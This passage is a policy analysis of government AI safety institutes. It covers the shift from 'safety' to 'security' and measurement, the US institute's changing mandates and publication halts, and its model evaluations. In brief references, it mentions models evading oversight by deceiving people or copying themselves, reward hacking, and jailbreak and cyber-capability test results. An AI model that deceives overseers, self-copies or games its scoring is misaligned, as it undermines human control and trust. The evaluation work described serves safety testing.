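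If governments created these institutes because of a geopolitical threat, their founding documents should show it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists no rival state among the risks and calls for international cooperation. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It names two main sources of danger from frontier AI, deliberate misuse and systems that do not do what humans intend, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

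The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a similar account of the discussions. Participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing, while military use "was not the main subject of discussion". Many also agreed that governments should look beyond their usual groupings and work with countries whose interests differed from their own.

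This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that wants China's signature will not list China as a threat. A meeting on the second day provides better evidence. Ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies agreed there to work together on testing models, and neither China nor any Chinese company was among them. According to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), governments would work with others that had "aligned interests" and would test for risks to national security, public safety and society. Britain launched its institute as a contribution to this smaller group's work.

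Even without China present, though, the participants wanted to test models for harmful capabilities and did not name a rival as a reason. When the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, introduced the institute to Parliament, she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The phrase comes from American alarm at a Soviet satellite during the Cold War, but Donelan used it for humanity's surprise at "a technology of our own creation", not for a threat from another country.

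The Seoul summit of May 2024 followed the same pattern. The same ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of institutes among "key partners", in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). A larger group of 27 countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). China took part in the talks but did not sign, according to The Independent. The ministerial statement gives two examples of severe risk, neither of which involves a foreign government. A model might help "non-state actors" make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

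So the founders mostly feared the technology, while rivalry affected whom they invited to test it. Judging by their stated reasons, the AI institutes are more like the recombinant DNA committee of 1974 than the Atomic Energy Commission. The texts that created the institutes show little sign that they were meant to help secure a lead over China, though private motives may have been different. The United States had already restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, and officials who wanted such a lead could have seen a testing network of allies as useful.

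Geopolitical rivalry became prominent after most of the AI safety institutes had opened. They are therefore less typical of bodies created under geopolitical threat, but more useful for studying how rivalry affects a safety body, because the same institutes can be compared before and after.

Rivalry became prominent in official speeches at the Paris summit in February 2025. The American vice president, JD Vance, told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned them against deals with authoritarian states. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final statement, which China signed. Within days Britain renamed its institute, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American one. By July 2026, Brookings, a Washington think tank, was writing of "a widening US-China divide" at that summer's AI summits.

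But the emphasis on safety had begun to weaken earlier. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. In May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office, South Korea dropped "safety" from the title and put innovation and inclusivity beside safety on the agenda. France then hosted the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit. The emphasis shifted because the hosts had their own industries to promote and poorer countries wanted access to the technology as well as protection from it, and neither reason depends on Washington's view of China.

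### Eight bodies compared

The table lists the bodies in order of founding. A change of name refers to the body's English name.

| Body | Founded, and host | Legal basis | Published money | Name or remit | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024, European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | Name unchanged; gained enforcement powers | Can investigate and fine developers |
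| Japan | February 2024, a government IT agency | Government decision | ¥380 million in one supplementary budget | Keeps "Safety" | Plans to expand; new AI bill in preparation |
| Singapore | May 2024, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for its host centre, from 2022 | Keeps "Safety" | Active in the international network |
| South Korea | November 2024, a state electronics institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | No separate long-term total | The act provides for a "safety" institute | In the network, which met in Seoul in July |
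| Canada | November 2024, the federal innovation department | Government programme | C$50 million over five years | Keeps "Safety" | Renewed its partnership with Britain in October |
| France | January 2025, several existing bodies, led partly from the prime minister's security secretariat | Government decision, with no new legal entity | None of its own | "Evaluation and Security" from the start | Active in the network |
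| India | January 2025, the IT ministry, with universities and other partners | Government programme | About ₹205 million for the wider safety programme | "Safety" from the start | Outside the network |
| China | February 2025, an association of laboratories and institutes | Association, not a government agency | None | "Safety and Development" from the start | Outside the network |

Only the EU and South Korean bodies are based in legislation. The South Korean act lets the government run an institute but does not give the institute itself the power to block a model.

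The EU AI Office has something close to a dual mandate. In 2024 it had a unit for AI safety, which the Atlantic Council counted among the measures that led to the network, but also units for innovation and for research in AI and robotics. The office has had both tasks from the beginning, so this is not conversion. China's association was also set up for both development and safety. Chinese institutions launched it in Paris as their counterpart to the foreign institutes, and it lets them speak to foreign researchers through one organisation, but it has no central testing staff comparable to Britain's.

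France gave its institute no legal identity or separate budget. The institute coordinates four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. This made it cheap and quick to set up, with staff who already had testing experience. But such an institute is easy to neglect, because its staff answer mainly to other employers.

Japan's institute has a similar problem. The Cabinet Office briefing counted 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, and described the institute's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. Britain's institute had more than 200 staff. Its initial budget of £100 million was roughly 50 times Japan's 380 million yen, though the two sums may cover different periods. In December 2025 the Japanese government drafted a plan to double the institute's staff, according to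 Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. Even then, it would have less than a third of the staff Britain's already had.

Japan is spending far more on building AI than on its safety institute. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government will give up to 1 trillion yen over five years to a project led by SoftBank to develop a Japanese model. The first year's 387.3 billion yen is about 1,000 times the institute's 380 million. Some gap is expected, because training a large model costs much more than testing one. But the institute started out small. If it looks weak in a few years, weak design would fit better, of the explanations compared earlier, than a later turn toward promotion.

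### The network that dropped "safety"

The network promised in Seoul began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on risks, shared testing methods, common ways to interpret the results, and helping more countries take part. The members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

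The network's members ran three joint tests in the first year. The first was a trial run on one of Meta's Llama models, to find out whether institutes that gave a model the same test would get the same results. Small differences in method changed the scores. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards often worked somewhat less well outside English. The third, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. Japan's Cabinet Office says the country's institute leads the network's work on joint testing.

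The exercises were useful but modest. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Swahili is a danger to people in Kenya, and a company testing mostly in English could miss the failure. But the models in the first two tests were already public, so the institutes' findings could not have delayed their release.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. The government explained the change as a renewed focus on long-term priorities, and described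 public trust as vital to adopting AI and creating jobs. It did not say who had proposed the new name.

The old name gave the network's purpose, whereas the new one describes only its methods, which can serve protection or competition equally well.

The network's later work suggests that slightly more than its name had changed. In early 2026 it published a list of points its members agreed on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose and reporting uncertainty, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. That is true of evaluations in general, but a network whose stated purpose was to minimise harm would have had less reason to leave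 the question open.

None of this amounts to conversion. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers topics including choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers that members published on their own. Canada's institute argued for being open about methods but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision their test would inform. All of this could help safety testers do better work, although members also presented the guide as a way to promote "trusted adoption".

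Britain still coordinated the network in 2026. It also wants a larger diplomatic role, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warned that it would need both the United States and China, which is outside the network.

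### Whether the others copied Washington and London

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other: they face pressure from those they depend on, they copy each other when unsure what works, and their staff have similar training. All three could apply to AI safety institutes, which needed access to American models, began with little experience and hired from a small group of specialists.

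Copying explains the founding of many institutes very well. Japan's Cabinet Office presented its institute as following the British and American ones after Bletchley. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) gives the institute's original Japanese name, which is "AI Safety Institute" spelled out phonetically, an even plainer sign of copying. Leaders at the Seoul summit then encouraged others to join in by supporting efforts "to create or expand" safety institutes, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). South Korea pledged to form one, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes, and that several of these institutes use British testing software.

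Most other institutes kept "safety" in their names after Britain and the United States dropped it in 2025, which suggests that governments had stopped copying those two countries. Japan, Singapore and Canada kept the word, even though Japan and Canada both got new prime ministers that year. Australia announced a new AI Safety Institute in November 2025, after both Britain and the United States had given up the name.

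Germany picked a name close to the new British one in June 2026, when its National Security Council agreed to set up an "AI Security Institute" (DE-AISI). This makes Germany look like a better example of copying, but it had security reasons of its own. According to Wählisch, the idea gained attention during a public debate about whether criminals or others could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack German banks. The choice between "safety" and "security" exists mainly in the English name, because the German word *Sicherheit*, like the Chinese *anquan*, covers both.

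Germans disagree about the institute's remit, which will matter more than its name. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only frontier models' threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would also include privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in work and healthcare. Bitkom's version would be narrow from the start, and it would leave most of the industry's products unexamined, which gives the industry a reason to prefer it. Four cities are also competing to host the institute, which suggests that some politicians see it partly as a way to help the local economy.

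Other governments changed their vocabulary most readily in texts they wrote jointly with Britain or the United States. The network is one example, and Canada's agreement with Britain is another. The agreement began in 2024 as a "Science of AI Safety Partnership". In October 2026 the two governments renewed it as a partnership on "AI security", with intelligence-sharing channels for sensitive reports, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada's institute kept its name, and a Canadian minister had convened a meeting on AI safety the month before the renewal. This looks more like negotiation than imitation, because a joint text needs words that every party can accept, while a government can use different ones at home.

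The other members may have been more accommodating because they depend on the United States. The leading developers are mostly American, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt even Britain's early access to their models. An institute that wants such access has good reason not to argue with the US government over a name. But there is no direct evidence that this dependence decided the network's new name, and the members may just have wanted to keep the United States in the network.

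Japan is the best test of whether a country's own rivalries change its AI safety institute, because its government now talks openly about national competition in AI. In November 2026 the government planned to state in its main security documents that it aims to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). It also wanted to rely less on other countries, which would include its American ally. Earlier that month, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France but did not sign the meeting's final document (Ziegler, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, 2026).

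Japan's institute is still called a safety institute. In a July 2026 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) described its aim as balancing the promotion of innovation with the reduction of risk. This is poor evidence of a recent turn toward promotion, because the Bletchley Declaration had already asked governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach.

The Japanese government is also strengthening its protective powers. Its 2025 AI law was mainly meant to promote the use of AI and gave officials only weak powers to investigate companies. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that an expert panel outlined a new bill on 27 November 2026, two days after the news about the security documents. The bill would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to prevent cyberattacks. The reason given was the growing number of attacks that use AI. Japan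 is therefore stepping up both promotion and protection, as in the rows of the two-task model where both rewards rise, without asking its small safety institute to do the promoting.

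## The US AI institute, from 2023 to today

Unlike Japan, the United States wrote national competition into its AI institute's mandate. The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, after an executive order on AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

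No statute has authorized any of these versions of the institute. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the institute then operated for more than four months without its founding order or a new mandate.

### Three mandates side by side

The 2023 column combines the Commerce Department's original announcement with the description in NIST's August 2024 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The other two columns come from the task lists issued under the institute's later names.

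| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research | Same | Replaced |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Same | Kept |
| Harms | "A range of risk areas", including cyber, biological and chemical misuse | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Same | Narrowed |
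| Guidelines | Safety, security, testing, and identifying AI-generated content | Security, plus help with voluntary standards | Same | Narrowed |
| Adversaries' AI | Not mentioned | Assess its capabilities, its adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence | Same | Added |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Same | Added |
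| International standards | Work with allies on shared methods | Ensure US dominance | Same | Replaced |

All the substantive changes came in June 2025. The 2026 list differs only in using "SI" for "AI" and in small edits about which parts of NIST the institute works with.

The word "demonstrable" matters most for safety. Officials can demonstrate a cyber risk by getting a model to write a working attack, but they cannot easily demonstrate in advance that people will lose control of a future model. The word could therefore rule out work on loss of control, one of the two main dangers named in the Bletchley Declaration, but in practice it hasn't done so completely. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, one team studies "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. In autumn 2026 the institute also published advice on preparing for incidents during training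 and evaluation, which covers accidents inside the developers' own systems.

Opposing foreign regulation and seeking dominance of standards are promotional tasks. Some of the foreign rules the institute is supposed to resist, such as parts of the EU's AI Act, exist to prevent the harms it tests for. NIST's list of the institute's output includes no work against foreign regulation, though such diplomacy would produce few publications. The tasks don't create a dual mandate, because Lutnick set them and another secretary could remove them.

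The first mandate also had some promotional language. NIST expected the AI Safety Institute's tests and guidelines to "help accelerate safe AI innovation". This resembles the "pro-innovation" wording in other countries' founding documents and is much weaker than an instruction to seek dominance.

### The "super intelligence" order

The government-wide change of term came from the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that Trump signed on 29 September. By the next day, NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. NASA cited the order when it retitled an explainer, now Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). The National Science Foundation's page on AI research is now titled *Super Intelligence* as well. Because the change applied across the government, it is not evidence of what the government wanted from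 this institute in particular.

The rest of the name changed slightly. Swapping the terms alone would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but officials put "advancing innovation" ahead of standards, perhaps only to keep a familiar abbreviation. Since the tasks stayed the same, the word order is weak evidence of anything.

The policies announced alongside the order could matter more. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the White House unveiled a voluntary accord with AI companies the same day, and that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were policing themselves, the Associated Press reported in *Staff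 at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), carried by ABC News.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to put the accord into effect with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards.

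This overlaps with the institute's existing work. CAISSI is supposed to be industry's main contact in government and to help companies develop voluntary standards. If companies deal with the Force instead and write the standards themselves, the institute will lose much of its role even if its mandate stays the same. The White House has been open about its priorities. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it."

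### Agreements with American developers

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing safety risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement was about safety risks, whereas the 2026 one is about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and understanding "the state of international AI competition". Both are press releases, and the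 contracts may have changed less than the announcements did.

The testers' access seems to have improved. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so staff can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS.

The AI Safety Institute set up TRAINS in November 2024, under Biden and before the institute was renamed, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described the taskforce's purpose as addressing national security concerns and strengthening American leadership in AI innovation. The turn toward national security had therefore started before Trump took office,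 though it was then one part of a broader programme.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) interpreted the May agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, which was to innovate quickly without guardrails to beat China. The agreements extended pre-deployment testing to three more companies, which a government that cared only about speed would have had little reason to do. But later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026).

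It is hard to know how much difference the testing makes. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one. The American testers may have reported theirs privately. They did find two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI credited to them in September 2025 and fixed within one business day.

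### Published evaluations of Chinese and American models

NIST has published at least eight full evaluations of named models or groups of models.

| Date | Model | Developer's country | Notable result or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | United States | Joint test with Britain before release |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | United States | Joint test with Britain before release |
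| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | Easier to hijack than American models |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | Joint test with Britain; well below the best American models at hacking |
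| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | Assessed for hacking ability |

The total is six Chinese evaluations to two American ones. Since June 2025 it has been six to none.

The count of public reports gives a misleading picture of how the institute's staff spend their time. Most of their testing has probably been of American models, while nearly all the institute's recent public reports have been about Chinese ones. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. If the two reports on American models are the only ones it published from that work, the public has seen results from less than 5% of those evaluations.

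Some of this has an innocent explanation. American developers share unreleased models in confidence, whereas the Chinese models in the table have open weights, which anyone can download and run. NIST can test and discuss those models without permission. A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards, so warning people may be the only protective step left.

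NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) is a good example of protective work. The two institutes tested the model in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Real networks are harder to attack in some ways, because the simulation had no active defenders and contained a route its designers had deliberately built in. The model also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tests based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying, which is useful for a hospital or a bank to know.

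The institute also estimates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. It combines many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's overall ability in June 2026 was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, a gap of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of an American model from February 2026, a gap of about four months.

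Defenders can use CAISI's estimate of how far DeepSeek V4 trails American models to judge how long they have before anyone can download a dangerous capability, but Digital Watch's headline, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, emphasized the competitive result. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek was more promotional. Besides security tests, it included a comparison of the cost of using Chinese and American models, which matters much more to sales than to safety.

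Even so, the security warnings were not just propaganda for American companies. On 17 September 2026 the institute assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledged that the model could help defenders.

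### What stopped in June 2026

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, this conflicts with NIST's pages, where the assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, had been online since September. On 24 November the institute released another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

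Earlier reports described a narrower halt. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that the instruction covered reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Nobody seems to have published the instruction, so its exact scope is uncertain.

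In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that results "are no longer being published". The letter also quoted the July evaluation of Kimi K3, which NIST had put online three weeks earlier, so Khanna must have meant something other than assessments of Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that the White House stopped public reports on the leading American models and allowed, or soon allowed again, reports on Chinese ones. Guidance continued throughout, and Transformer's sources said that testing did too.

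The halt therefore ended less than the headlines suggested, since the institute had not published a full evaluation of an American model since December 2024. But it also ruled out further ones just as American models were becoming much more dangerous.

The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain the pattern very well, because NIST described in detail the hacking abilities of Chinese models that anyone could already download, or that their developers were about to release. Officials could reasonably cite that risk to withhold methods, or details about models that are still secret. But the Kimi K3 report included average scores for the best American models, and NIST could presumably publish similar scores for individual American models after their release, as the federal road safety agency does with crash tests of named cars.

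### Classified testing under other agencies

The executive order behind the pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Trump signed it on 2 June. It made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. They must consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention the institute.

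The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out any licensing requirement.

The advantage of putting the NSA in charge is that it has more experience of attacking computers than any other American agency, while the institute's mandate covers only unclassified evaluations. However, the NSA's own spies have uses for a model that is good at finding flaws, so the agency may be excellent at assessing what a model can do but judge poorly whether the public should hear about it. CISA could represent defenders, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described it as "in tatters" after its staff cuts.

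Outsiders cannot check how the process works. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

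Members of both parties objected to the secrecy, though for different reasons. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the institute publish as much as possible, arguing that its work supported American leadership and helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". So one of the institute's defenders valued its safety reports partly as a way to promote American leadership. Khanna's letter focused more on models that escape control.

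### Money, staff and directors

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for 2026, about the same as in 2024. The Associated Press put this at an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much, mainly because it also counted a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brought the American total to about $15 million for the year. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

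The institute's appropriation is small even within the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, received $235 million for 2026, more than 23 times as much.

Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one. If the British institute has a little over 200 people, the American one has fewer than about 70. The American institute has a strong technical reputation and employs Paul Christiano, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. In December 2025 it advertised for engineers and for experts in hacking and biology, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. By 30 September 2026 all six of its teams were listed as "not hiring at this time". A hiring freeze alone doesn't show that an organisation is shrinking, but the Associated Press also reported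 departures.

The institute's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start, which makes the resignation look less like a protest. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the institute still had no permanent leader in November.

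### The House bill

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the institute a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation. This is only a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more. Transformer attributed the low figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million.

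The legal protection would probably be worth more to an institute in this position than the extra $10 million, because a secretary could no longer rewrite its tasks in a press release. But a statute would not make companies submit their models or, as the recent history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests, reliably protect a director.

The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's main job is economic growth. Senators made the same argument about export controls in 1983. A longer draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have the institute license private auditors of AI models. Developers would need an auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. That draft stalled, largely because it would also have overridden many state AI laws.

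Congress has tended to take an interest after incidents. In August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Conversion, narrowing or hollowing out

Most of the evidence for conversion comes from the institute's official wording. Its mandate includes promotional tasks, its second name dropped "safety", and many of its public reports compare the United States with China. Some of its daily work also supports the case, since the Applied Systems team measures how much AI raises productivity, which is more useful for selling AI than for making it safe.

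But conversion means that a promotional task determines what most of the staff do, and the institute's teams do not fit that description. Three of the six work on agent security, chemical and biological risks, and hacking. The Frontier Assessment team tests American models before release and also tracks foreign ones. Nobody outside the institute knows how many people each team has, so the balance of work could differ from what the list of teams suggests. Still, an institute that had switched to promotion would be unlikely to spend so much effort finding out whether American products are dangerous.

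There is much stronger evidence that the institute's mandate has narrowed. Since June 2025 the mandate has concentrated on national security, and it no longer includes broader work such as identifying AI-generated content. The narrowing is incomplete, as the advice on training incidents shows, and the harms it still covers are among the worst. Someone mainly worried about engineered pathogens might prefer the new mandate.

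"Hollowing out" describes the institute better in 2026 than in 2025. The White House removed one director within days and restricted what the institute could publish. Officials also made important decisions without it. The institute had apparently tested a model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work, so Transformer's writers may be inclined to think that safety testers deserve more influence, but the events they listed are hard to dismiss for that reason.

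The institute has never had much money or any power over companies, and its weak design explains this better than a later decline does. It has gained agreements with more developers and better access to their models, but its role has narrowed. In 2026 the White House reduced its independence and, to a lesser extent, its ability to tell the public what it had found.

### Reporting to the White House

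The institute formally reports to NIST's director, who answers to Lutnick. The Associated Press reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument deserves to be taken seriously, because the decision on Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle among people the president listened to, and the testers were not among them. Direct access to the president might have put their results in front of the people deciding. The British institute has benefited from something similar,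 since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

The White House had already used its influence over the institute, mostly to weaken it. The British institute's closeness to the prime minister has not stopped it from publishing or from getting its findings into American companies' safety documents. To benefit from similar closeness to the White House, the American institute would need a permanent director whom the White House could not remove after four days, and permission to publish results on American models.

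The arrangement's informality makes the problem worse. If an official asks for a change to a report through a formal channel, there is a record that Congress can later request, but an official who asks by phone may leave no record.

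## The UK AI institute, from 2023 to today

The British institute moved in the opposite direction from the American one. It grew out of a taskforce whose job was mostly to promote AI and became a safety body in just over six months.

### From building AI to testing it

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it responsibility for "accelerating the UK's capability" in these models. Ministers wanted public services to have "sovereign" AI and Britain to be a "science and technology superpower by 2030". The money was for infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

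The plan also included safety. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the most important capability Britain could develop. But she valued them largely because people and businesses would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

Rivalry may partly explain this promotional mission. The government had first announced the taskforce a month earlier, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy that called China an "epoch-defining" challenge. However, the April announcement named no rival and was mostly about economic growth and better public services.

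The taskforce's emphasis moved toward safety in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as "a key focus" for the months before the Bletchley summit. The institute's voluntary testing began with AI companies' promises of early or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. The government still expected the taskforce to build up British capabilities.

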